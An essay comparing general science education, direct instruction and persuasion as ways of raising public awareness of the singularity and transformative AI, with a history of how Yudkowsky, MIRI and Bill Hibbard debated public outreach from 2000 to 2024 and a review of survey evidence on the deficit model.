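# Raising Public Awareness of the Singularity: Science Education, Direct Instruction and Persuasion Compared

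## The three approaches and how their effects are measured

The singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, making change very fast and hard to foresee. People who expect it, or who expect something less dramatic but still enormous from artificial intelligence, have long disagreed about how to get others to take it seriously. Some would teach general science and clear thinking and trust people to draw their own conclusions. Others would teach the subject itself. A third group would campaign for a conclusion, most often that the danger is serious and governments should act.

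The dispute is hard to settle partly because some judge success by how well people understand the argument and others by how worried they become. Students may worry less once they understand the argument better, and a lecture can leave an audience more worried but unable to explain why.

### The prediction

The central argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not mainly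 raising an alarm.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, attached the word "singularity" to that argument. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, when discussing how technology was accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, but he thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress. Vinge used it for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He expected the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, hardware would fall short of the brain, engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work, and the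 world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "wakes up".

The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he bases it on long-run trends, above all the falling price of computation. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs how he gets from price to date. In its account, the computing capacity that people produce in a year would, by the mid-2040s, be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, extend their own brains and adapt as they go, whereas Vinge wrote that the human era would end. A poll respondent who says she has heard of the singularity may be thinking of either version.

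Many researchers now prefer a plainer term, transformative AI. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry points out that this definition is based on AI's effects, while older terms are based on its capabilities. Superintelligence, for instance, means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that only sped up research in a few important sciences could transform the world without being superintelligent or improving itself. So a person can expect transformative AI and still reject the idea of the singularity. The newer term is also imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) says it is far from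 obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean.

### What teachers and campaigners do with the same curve

**General science education** means teaching science, numeracy or reasoning without arguing for any view about future AI. For example, a lesson on exponential growth might use an illustration that Fortune reports as one of Kurzweil's favourites. Seven years into its fifteen-year schedule, the Human Genome Project had finished 1% of the work, and critics called the goal impossible. But 1% doubled every year passes 100% in seven years, and the project finished on time.

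The teacher aims to correct exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating anything that grows by repeated doubling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which even highly educated people who knew of the bias still showed it. If the lesson works, the student can calculate exponential growth and has learned to distrust linear estimates, but she has no new opinion about AI. Teachers who hope she will form one are relying on her to apply the lesson to AI unprompted, and often on the deficit model, the assumption that people hold wrong attitudes to science because they lack knowledge.

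That step is longer than it looks, because exponential growth is not yet the intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the difference. Write $A$ for the capability of AI systems and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes as long as the last. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings themselves speed up. With $r = 2$, each takes half as long as the one before: if the first takes four years, the next take two years, then one, then six months, and the curve reaches infinity at year eight. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real machines to follow the curve all the way, and Kurzweil too treats the word as a metaphor. Still, a student who has mastered the genome example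 has learned the case $r = 1$. Good's argument needs each improvement to hasten the next, and nothing in the lesson bears on whether AI research has that property.

AI literacy lessons come somewhat closer to the subject because they teach how AI systems work and how to use and judge them, but they cover only systems that already exist.

**Direct instruction** means teaching about transformative AI itself, including the arguments and counterarguments, so that learners can explain them. A teacher in 2026 could base the lesson on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. As AI systems get better at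 AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further.

The second half of the lesson would be the four frictions that Chan and colleagues set against this loop:

- Research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.
- Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither may grow fast enough.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
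- Some work simply takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, which puts a floor under what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. On his analysis a true vertical curve requires that time to shrink towards zero.

The evidence on these frictions is uneven, and a good teacher would tell students so. For the first friction, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of the "returns to research effort", a number that is above 1 if progress would accelerate once machines did all the research. The central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are based on limited data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on slow processes.

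After such a lesson, students should be able to explain the mechanism and what could stop it, whether or not they believe it. A student who concludes that training time will hold the process back has learned as much as one who leaves alarmed.

**Persuasion** is communication designed to move the audience to a chosen belief, level of concern or action. The maker of a campaign video chooses the outcome first, then picks material that supports it. He might take three things from the same paper: the steep curve, Hinton's name and Anthropic's striking report that its systems completed 26% of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. He would probably leave out training time. He would end by asking viewers to write to their representative. Everything in the video could be true, and he would judge its success by how many viewers moved toward the chosen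 outcome.

A persuader might also leave out the exponential curve. Trippenbach and colleagues, who write as campaigners, treat exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, as a reason to talk to the public about jobs and children instead. A science teacher would try to correct this bias.

Real materials sometimes mix instruction with persuasion. Chan and colleagues close with recommendations to policymakers, which a teacher would have to present as claims for the class to weigh. GovAI (2026), the research institute where Chan works, summarises the paper on a web page of the same title. The summary keeps the 26% and the prospect of millions of additional researchers. It mentions diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks as obstacles that the feedback loop could overcome, but omits limits on computing power and the length of training runs. Such omissions are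 ordinary in a summary, but they move the text somewhat from instruction towards persuasion.

### Five outcomes

Reports on outreach often say that it "raised awareness", which can mean any of five things.

1. **Having heard of the idea.** A pollster can ask for a yes or a no.
2. **Being able to explain it.** The learner has to give the argument, and ideally an objection, in her own words or pick them out on a test.
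3. **Thinking it likely.** Researchers usually ask for a probability.
4. **Being concerned.** This is a feeling about the outcome, and it can run high at a low probability.
5. **Giving it priority, or acting.** Here the issue competes with others. Its salience, meaning how much it weighs with people when nobody has prompted them to think of it, matters more than agreement with a statement that an interviewer reads out.

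People can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it and think of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which is a far smaller change. They have heard of the idea but could not explain it. In polling by the research group Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, yet they worried substantially less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. About 60% of people in various polls say that loss of control over AI concerns them, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranks AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

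A single intervention can also do well on one outcome and not on another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and had them read articles on AI safety. Participants mostly liked the articles, so the intervention would have looked successful if only their ratings had been collected. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had changed anyone's opinion.

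In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the physicist Greg Kestin and the campaigner Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event at Harvard. Soares gave a talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. They asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before the event, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. It reached 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

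The share of people who were very or completely confident in their probability estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. But they asked no question that tested whether anyone could explain the argument, so the same rise would appear if the audience had gained conviction without understanding.

### Study designs and what they miss

The Harvard survey was a pre/post study, in which researchers question the same people before and after an event, often without a comparison group. Without one, they can't tell how much the answers would have changed anyway, for instance because people thought harder about the question the second time. In a survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different material and comparing their answers, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the material. They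 usually can't tell from such an experiment whether people would have watched the material at home or would still give the same answer a month later.

Both designs can suffer from demand effects, which are changes in answers that occur because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. The risk is greatest when the researcher asks people to describe their own change. In Noah Wilson's pilot experiment, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said that they had become more concerned. They could easily have guessed which answer the researcher wanted. Asking about their level of concern before and after, or comparing it with that of a separate group that read something else, would reduce this risk. Kestin and Soares polled their audience anonymously before and after one of them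 spoke, but they concede that anonymity cannot remove the social pressure in a room where the speaker has just argued for a high number.

Selection is a separate difficulty, since the results depend on who attends and who answers. About 180 people came to the Harvard event, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for 89. Those 89 began at a median of 50%. AI researchers in a separate 2023 survey, which asked a similar question without the clause about unimpeded development, had a median of 5%. Results from such an audience are weak evidence of how the talk would go in a town hall, and the direction of the error is not obvious. People who are already committed have less room to change their answers, but they may also be more willing to agree with the speaker.

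### From one audience to a population

A large effect on a small audience may matter less than a small effect on a large one. To compare a course, a film and an experiment on the same scale, one can multiply four quantities:

> population change = share reached × share who finish × average change among them × fraction of that change that lasts

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign video reaches 20% of adults and half of them watch it to the end. Suppose also that these viewers' estimate of the likelihood of transformative AI rises by 10 points on average, and that half of the rise lasts. The average estimate among all adults then goes up by only 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, despite the 10-point rise among viewers.

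The formula assumes that people who never see the video, or who switch it off, do not change. The true figure would be larger if word of mouth spread the effect, and smaller if the video irritated the public. Each of the five outcomes also needs its own calculation, because a video might raise concern by 10 points without raising scores on a test of the argument.

Most published studies report only the third quantity, and applying it to a different audience is risky. At Harvard, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their probability by 12 points on average. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3, and among the 10 self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. A campaign that reached mostly newcomers might therefore have a larger effect per viewer than the 6-point average suggests, if the newcomers stayed to the end, but only one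 person in the matched sample had heard nothing about the subject before that evening.

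## How the singularity movement argued about going public, 2000 to 2024

People who expect a singularity have long disagreed about whether to aim at newcomers or at people already close to the subject. The first people to organise around the idea had no experiments on outreach to consult, so they argued from a few website statistics, memories of how they had been convinced and, above all, what they expected the machine to do. In 2000 the most prominent of them wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible and feared that wide publicity would hinder this, but by 2024 his institute was asking governments to halt the work.

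### The plan of January 2000

In *The Plan to Singularity*, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) described how a small group could cause the singularity on purpose. The group would build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and surpasses human level through the loop of self-improvement that Good had described. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought a superhuman intelligence might be powerful enough to prevent this if it came first.

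Outreach therefore had to support the construction work. Yudkowsky called this part of the plan "memetics strategy" (a meme is an idea that spreads from mind to mind). It had two conflicting goals, to win more supporters and to avoid creating opponents. Nobody yet opposed the project, and he hoped to keep it that way. He thought the easiest path was to rely on rich Silicon Valley believers and open-source programmers, with no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity".

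He set out three stages.

- **Recruits.** The first task was to find founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers". Yudkowsky named the outlets where he expected to find them: the technology site Slashdot, the magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science fiction magazines. As a rule of thumb he assumed at least 1,000 readers for each person who would actually help. He meant people who read the piece, as opposed to web hits or subscribers who skipped the page, and he took the order of magnitude from one of his own websites. An audience already comfortable with advanced technology might do ten times better.
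- **Silicon Valley.** Once an institute existed to look reputable, supporters would launch a "Silicon Crusade" through articles in *Wired* and well-known converts such as the open-source advocate Eric S. Raymond. Yudkowsky had given up on approaching such people directly. Most of them had protected themselves against strangers with causes, so they would have to read an article and get in touch themselves.
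- **The general public.** This stage was to begin only when necessary, or when the movement had the resources to handle a public row. If supporters waited until a row had started, they would lose the initiative. But if they could get all the way to the singularity without its ever becoming a public policy issue, Yudkowsky wrote, "I think maybe we should."

He did not expect that working quietly would remain possible. It depended on people outside a technology-loving minority either not hearing of the singularity or not believing in it, which he called "a pretty fragile situation". He thought that if his side did not spread the idea, someone else would. Since everyone would find out eventually, he considered it "somewhat moot" to ask whether a few enthusiasts may ethically decide the future of people who have never heard of the plan. But people who find out after the machine is running have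 no say in it.

### A simplified story that stays true

Yudkowsky saw a conflict between the standards of scientists, who should mention every serious objection, and those of magazine writers, who have 2,500 words and a reader who may stop reading. He thought the web had eased this conflict because a short article could now link to a long one, and he divided writing about the singularity accordingly.

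First-step documents are magazine articles, television interviews and any page that outsiders link to, and most of their audience has never heard of the subject. Second-step documents are the websites that these point to, for people who were interested, amused or horrified enough to follow the link. Third-step documents are all the rest, written for people who keep reading. He put the plan itself in this group.

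Yudkowsky proposed a rule meant to keep the short version honest, which he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave out the scale of what he expects, but the benefits, risks and moral reasoning must stay the same when the reader learns the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, a writer who expects AI-born "Powers" to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule breaks the rule if he tells newcomers about a few intelligence-enhanced humans making helpful scientific discoveries. He doesn't believe in the future he has described, and a reader who goes on to the full version will see that. Yudkowsky advised staying vague about the form the help would take, so that each reader imagines what she can and, if she later meets the larger version, blames her own imagination and not the author.

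This is better than lying, but it is only weakly honest, because the writer foresees the reader's misunderstanding and doesn't correct it. It also mainly protects readers who follow the link. Suppose 1,000 people read an article and 50 follow the link. The other 950 are left with the simplified version and never find out whether it was fair.

Yudkowsky said that how much to leave out depended on the audience's "future shock level", the level of technology a person is comfortable with, which may be well below the most advanced she has heard of. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with nanotechnology and human-level AI at 3 and the singularity at 4. He advised writers to try to avoid jumps of more than two levels, because he thought future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. A reader at level 2 could see concrete descriptions of level 4, and readers of *Wired* could be given level 3 material.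 He conceded that a jump of three might be unavoidable for the general public. He cited no test of the two-level limit or of future shock's effect on reactions.

Yudkowsky advised that an article for readers at levels 1 and 2 should mention AI and nanotechnology and convey that nobody can predict what enhanced minds would do, but should leave out the positive feedback central to Good's argument. A newcomer would learn the conclusion but not the reason for it, so such an introductory article is persuasion, with the instruction placed behind a link. He allowed an exception for writers short of space, who could ask what happens once AIs are doing the research that speeds up computers.

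He was open about appealing to emotion. He thought decades of television had taught people that unnatural means immoral, and that promising them eternal life would only confirm that belief. They needed moral reasons that felt higher than their fear, such as the chance to heal the world. In his view, writers could appeal only to emotions they felt themselves. They could present the hopes before the risks, since someone attached to the goal may accept a necessary risk, but it would be unethical to use that attachment to persuade people that there were no risks.

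On 2 January 2000, a day after announcing the plan on a mailing list, Yudkowsky posted a summary in mock-biblical English. In the "Ten Suggestions" in *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) advises writers to ask the audience to take the subject seriously, to keep a sense of humour, and to supply enough future shock for people to feel it, but not so much that they run "screaming into the night". Writers should offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before mentioning immortality. The ninth suggestion is to move the "endless caveats" that scientific training demands to the linked web pages. The tenth is that everything the writer says must be true.

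### From hastening to warning

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later in 2000. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) describes the founding aim as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then began to study how to give such a machine safe goals, which he called the Friendly AI problem. He concluded that the assumption about morality was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe.

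The plan of 2000 shows how large a reversal this was. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI is almost ready to run and the institute's board of directors loses its nerve. The directors interfere with the design and demand unworkable rules of behaviour, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Yudkowsky thought mature people would take the risk of leaving the seed AI alone. Three years later he thought the designers had to get the machine's goals right.

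The new aim called for a warning, but the institute still sought a small audience because it now wanted people who could solve a difficult technical problem. By MIRI's account, from about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities concerned with existential risk and with general problem-solving. Part of that work was training in rationality, which falls under general science education.

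### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Meanwhile, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was arguing for educating the public, the audience Yudkowsky wanted to leave until last. Hibbard (2001) put a book draft online in *Götterdämmerung* that included a chapter on "Public Education and Control". The chapter appeared in print the next year in his book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. In *Public Education and Control*, Hibbard (2002) warned that nobody could guarantee that machines would be designed for the happiness of all humans rather than the interests of a small group or of the machines themselves. He argued that this would happen only if "the public understands the issues and asserts control over intelligent machine design".

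Hibbard gave his full reasoning three years later in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He argued that intelligence is the ultimate source of power, so whoever sets the values of superhuman machines decides who has power over everyone else. With so much at stake, people will use every means they have to influence the outcome, which inevitably makes the question political. In a democracy, the popular will determines policy on issues the public cares about, while special interests usually get their way on other issues by lobbying. Hibbard observed that the largest investments in AI then came from people who wanted an advantage in financial markets or machines to replace soldiers. If the public stayed uninterested, such people would decide. His central thesis was therefore that machine ethics needed public education and "a broad public movement in favor of regulating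 intelligent machine design".

The two strategies differed on who should decide the deep questions about the singularity. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that these "cannot be made politically; they are, ultimately, engineering questions", and he wanted to keep them away from boards, governments and even a worldwide vote. Someone who believes that has little use for a mass audience, which can only interfere. Hibbard thought a mass audience was the only body with both the right to decide and some chance of resisting a power grab.

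Hibbard wanted superintelligent machines regulated, not banned. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for computer graphics specialists, Hibbard (2001) predicted that voters would find "wealth without work" too tempting to give up. He expected them to accept regulation once they understood the issues, as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. His proposed rule would require machines to love all humans unconditionally. By 2005 he had added a practical objection to a ban. He argued that outlaw projects could escape detection more easily as technology advanced, and that regulated superintelligent machines would be the best tool for catching them.

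He applied the deficit model to politics, assuming that people who understood the issue would approve of his policy, but he offered no evidence for this. His own essay gives reason to doubt it. He listed nine threats and opportunities that would compete for attention, including total unemployment, universal wealth, addictive virtual reality and the shock to religious belief when people befriend machines that seem conscious. He expected the resulting politics to be "complex and chaotic". People who learned about all nine might well organise around jobs and ignore the design of machine values.

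Hibbard also worried that if the intelligence explosion came soon after AI began to affect ordinary life, an informed public would have no time to form a policy. He hoped there would be a delay, because complex technologies usually hit unforeseen problems and a superintelligent machine would have to learn about the human world by interacting with it, which would be slow and hard to hide. He concluded that the movement should start early.

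No such movement appeared in the following decade, and Hibbard kept asking for one. In a 2008 note on his web page, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he compared AI with genetically modified crops, where he thought too little openness and regulation had helped to provoke irrational opposition. When the alumni magazine On Wisconsin profiled him in 2018, he was still advocating "public education and control over AI". He and the institute remained on good terms despite their disagreement. It gave one of his papers a prize in 2012 and made him a research associate.

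### Summits, pamphlets and the charge of religion

The institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it first held in 2006. That year, Hibbard complained that the programme should include someone who favoured regulating AI without banning it.

By the time of the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Summit drew about 1,000 people and coverage from TIME, NPR and The New York Times, and was beginning to make a profit. Speakers had included Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The institute held the event to spread the message, raise money and occasionally bring in a first-rate researcher. By Yudkowsky's old rule of thumb, 1,000 attendees would yield one helper, or perhaps ten, since people who buy a ticket to such a conference are self-selected. The plan doesn't count recruits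 from the audience, but it names three speakers who went on to do work important to the mission: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller.

Elsewhere in the strategy, the general public was a low priority. The institute's first aim was to solve research problems, and it planned to look for researchers at universities, the Math Olympiad and programming contests. Its second aim was to gather people and money. Of the nine items listed under that aim, "targeted interactions with the public" was eighth, with an NPR programme and the technology site Gizmodo as examples. The second item was recruiting supporters through the forum LessWrong, which then had over 100,000 unique visitors a month.

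Some supporters thought there was already too much evangelism, though not by the institute. One forum writer was embarrassed by a Facebook group that named 2045 as the latest date for the singularity and told members to send "SINGULARITY MESSAGES" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month. Braver members could approach people in the street. "Seriously, this practically is religion," the writer complained, and suggested that the institute might have to give up the word "singularity" because too many people now connected it with utopian storytelling. The institute had changed its name to MIRI by 2013. Another participant was more patient with the group. He pointed out that missionaries behave as they do because they are very confident, and that messaging strangers would make sense if awareness really made a good outcome more likely. Short emotional appeals do work for some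 causes, but he doubted that this was one of them.

That year a supporter opened a forum thread called *MIRI strategy* with the opposite complaint. He asked why MIRI had never produced a pamphlet, post or video to persuade ordinary readers that unfriendly AI was a serious danger. He argued that a convincing explanation could reach a million people, whereas proving a theorem produced only one theorem. He himself had needed about twenty minutes of conversation to be persuaded. He proposed that the institute write a plain explanation, show it to people from the target audience, revise it, test two versions against each other and distribute the better one as widely as possible. MIRI seemed not to have tried this.

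The main reply came from someone writing on MIRI's behalf whom the others called Luke, presumably Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time. He said Yudkowsky had spent the early years appealing directly to people about AI, which attracted people interested in future technology but not necessarily able to think well. All but a few of them gave "basically random" responses to basic arguments. Yudkowsky then wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and a Harry Potter novel about a boy scientist, and Luke said the readers these attracted were much more likely to do something useful. MIRI had also once tried a four-page pamphlet, which he said "accomplished nothing".

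He guessed that a charity that digs wells in Africa might need to hand out 1,000 pamphlets to get 5 people to take useful action, while a campaign about self-improving AI might need 100,000.

Five helpers from 100,000 pamphlets is a rate of 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the plan of 2000. The rates differ partly because Yudkowsky counted readers and the later writer counted pamphlets. If one recipient in twenty reads the pamphlet, 100,000 copies reach 5,000 readers, and 5 helpers among them matches the earlier rate. The two figures may therefore agree, but both are guesses and may be badly wrong. The first is based on one website, and the later writer qualified the second with "maybe". Both also count only active helpers. A pamphlet that produced none could still leave thousands of people somewhat better informed or somewhat more worried, and neither man tried to estimate that.

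Other participants agreed with trying to reach a few people but disagreed about which ones. One wanted MIRI to continue with senior academics, whose support would let younger researchers work on AI safety without ruining their careers. Another, who counted himself among the people building general AI, said that he and many colleagues remained unconvinced. He asked why anyone would make a video for the public before publishing a technical argument for those who might cause the disaster. The original poster's best answer to the pamphlet story was that one pamphlet's failure is weak evidence that the next would fail. He had found that an hour was enough to make intelligent outsiders take the danger seriously, and nobody had looked hard for a way to do it in writing. Nobody in the thread cited a trial that would settle the matter.

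### The worry that publicity speeds the race

In the 2013 proposal, the poster argued that a mathematical discovery might bring dangerous AI closer, whereas persuading one more person to worry could only help. Others in the movement came to doubt that persuasion was harmless. Explaining why a machine might be dangerous requires explaining how powerful it would be, and some listeners will then want to own it, or decide they should build it before someone less careful does.

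The plan of 2000 at least shows that people in the movement expected publicity to attract people who would build AI, because that was its purpose. Yudkowsky hoped that the project's "sheer coolness factor" would attract programmers, and wrote that every true hacker wants to code an AI and save the world. After he changed his mind, he could not control whether readers remembered the part about coding an AI or the part about saving the world.

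The evidence that this happened is mostly testimony. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in general AI, had helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know about the last of these, but he was also needling a critic. A commenter in the online discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) saw "a strong prima facie case" that publicising the danger had shortened the time until advanced AI arrives. He thought it had also helped to create the field of AI safety, and he had mixed feelings about the balance. He still leaned towards publicity, because he thought one should by default tell people if their lives are at risk.

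Nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. Large organisations had other reasons to build AI, as Hibbard's remark about traders and armies suggests, and faster chips would have made it more attractive anyway. Even if Altman is right, his examples concern a few founders and investors, the kind of people the movement had sought out. They are stronger evidence against the strategy of reaching an elite first than against telling the public, who can respond by voting but not by starting a laboratory.

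A supporter of publicity had earlier compared the singularity with climate change, where public attention helped push entrepreneurs towards clean energy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a warning that AI could outthink everyone may make AI more attractive to investors, whereas a warning about coal does not have this effect.

### The turn to the public in 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" in TIME magazine. He argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He thought preventing this would require at least an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement enforced by governments. He mentioned that many non-specialists had reacted sensibly on first hearing the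 argument. Under the rules of 2000, they should not have been ready for an idea at the top of the shock scale, yet it had not scared them away. Yudkowsky was reporting conversations, however, and had not surveyed anyone.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists and public figures. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could open up the discussion and let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. To get those signatures, the center had to leave out any mechanism, probability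 or policy, so the statement did not explain why the signatories were worried.

MIRI announced its own change in January 2024, putting policy and communications ahead of the research and technical outreach that had taken up most of its time. It said it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also said it had gained hope in the public, who had received the argument better than predicted. As evidence it cited the TIME article, the magazine's most visited page for a week, and a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

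These observations show that the argument had reached people and that some politicians would discuss it. Page views don't measure how many readers were persuaded, or for how long. MIRI wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It also thought that the groundwork could be useful later, if a serious but survivable accident alarmed governments.

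In a follow-up on communications, MIRI (2024) stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Twenty years after Hibbard proposed that the question was political, the institute had come to agree, but it rejected his policy. Hibbard wanted the public to regulate a technology that he thought nobody could stop, whereas MIRI wanted governments to stop it. MIRI described its communications as support for that goal, which makes them persuasion by the definitions used here, even though it also committed to being candid about its beliefs.

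Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's advantage still lay in research. She expected technical evidence presented to government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. A reader warned that if MIRI told everyone that making AI safe was extremely hard, and the next few years then brought progress, or something most people couldn't tell from progress, it would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader answered that MIRI should say what it believed anyway, and that if it turned out to be wrong about the difficulty, people should trust it less on other subjects and listen to whoever had been right.

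## General science education and views of future technology

Yudkowsky, Hibbard and their successors disagreed mostly about whom to tell about AI, and when. General science education avoids this question because the teacher doesn't discuss future AI. Its supporters expect that pupils will learn more science, that this will help them judge technical claims, and that as adults they will therefore reach a sounder view when somebody tells them that machines may soon outthink people.

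Schools can teach science, but it is less certain how that learning affects people's views of future technology. Researchers have spent decades studying whether people who know more science think differently about particular technologies, but they asked about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology rather than AI. Hardly anyone has studied whether good general judgement leads to a sound view of a machine that does not yet exist.

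### Does knowing science change attitudes to it?

The deficit model dates from the 1980s, when surveys showed that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments were already worried that public suspicion would lead to budget cuts. Many concluded that people resisted nuclear energy, genetic science and even microwave cooking out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would resist less once they understood the science. Their slogan was "to know science is to love it". Critics such as the sociologists Alan Irwin and Brian Wynne replied that attitudes also depend on trust in scientists, regulators and companies, and on practical knowledge that school quizzes don't cover. The model survived this criticism, and Meyer was still trying to explain why in 2016 (*In Science Communication, why does the Idea of a Public Deficit Always Return?*).

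The model predicts that knowledge makes people less afraid of new technology. Campaigners who hope that science lessons will make people worry about AI can therefore rely on the model only if AI is an exception.

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested the slogan on 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, most of them from between 1989 and 2004. They used the raw data rather than published results, partly because journals are more likely to publish positive findings. Respondents had answered between four and ten factual questions, usually true or false, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and had given opinions on science in general or on a particular field. For each survey, Allum and colleagues calculated how well the quiz score predicted the opinion after controlling for sex, age and education. They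 then pooled the 499 resulting estimates.

The pooled figure was 0.08, which means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the quiz (better than about 84% of people) holds an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than average. The result is statistically secure. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary surveys with no effect, the figure fell only to 0.05.

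The correlation is also very small, at 0.08. Squaring it gives roughly the share of the variation in attitudes that knowledge accounts for, which is about 0.6% ($0.08^2 = 0.0064$). If scores follow the usual bell curve and two people of the same age, sex and education are picked at random, the one who knows more science will have the more favourable attitude about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if knowledge and attitudes were unrelated.

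The results behind this average differ widely between fields. The coefficients below are sums of terms in the model that Allum and colleagues fitted, with separate columns for people who took a general science quiz and people who took one on biology and genetics.

| Attitude towards | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
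| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

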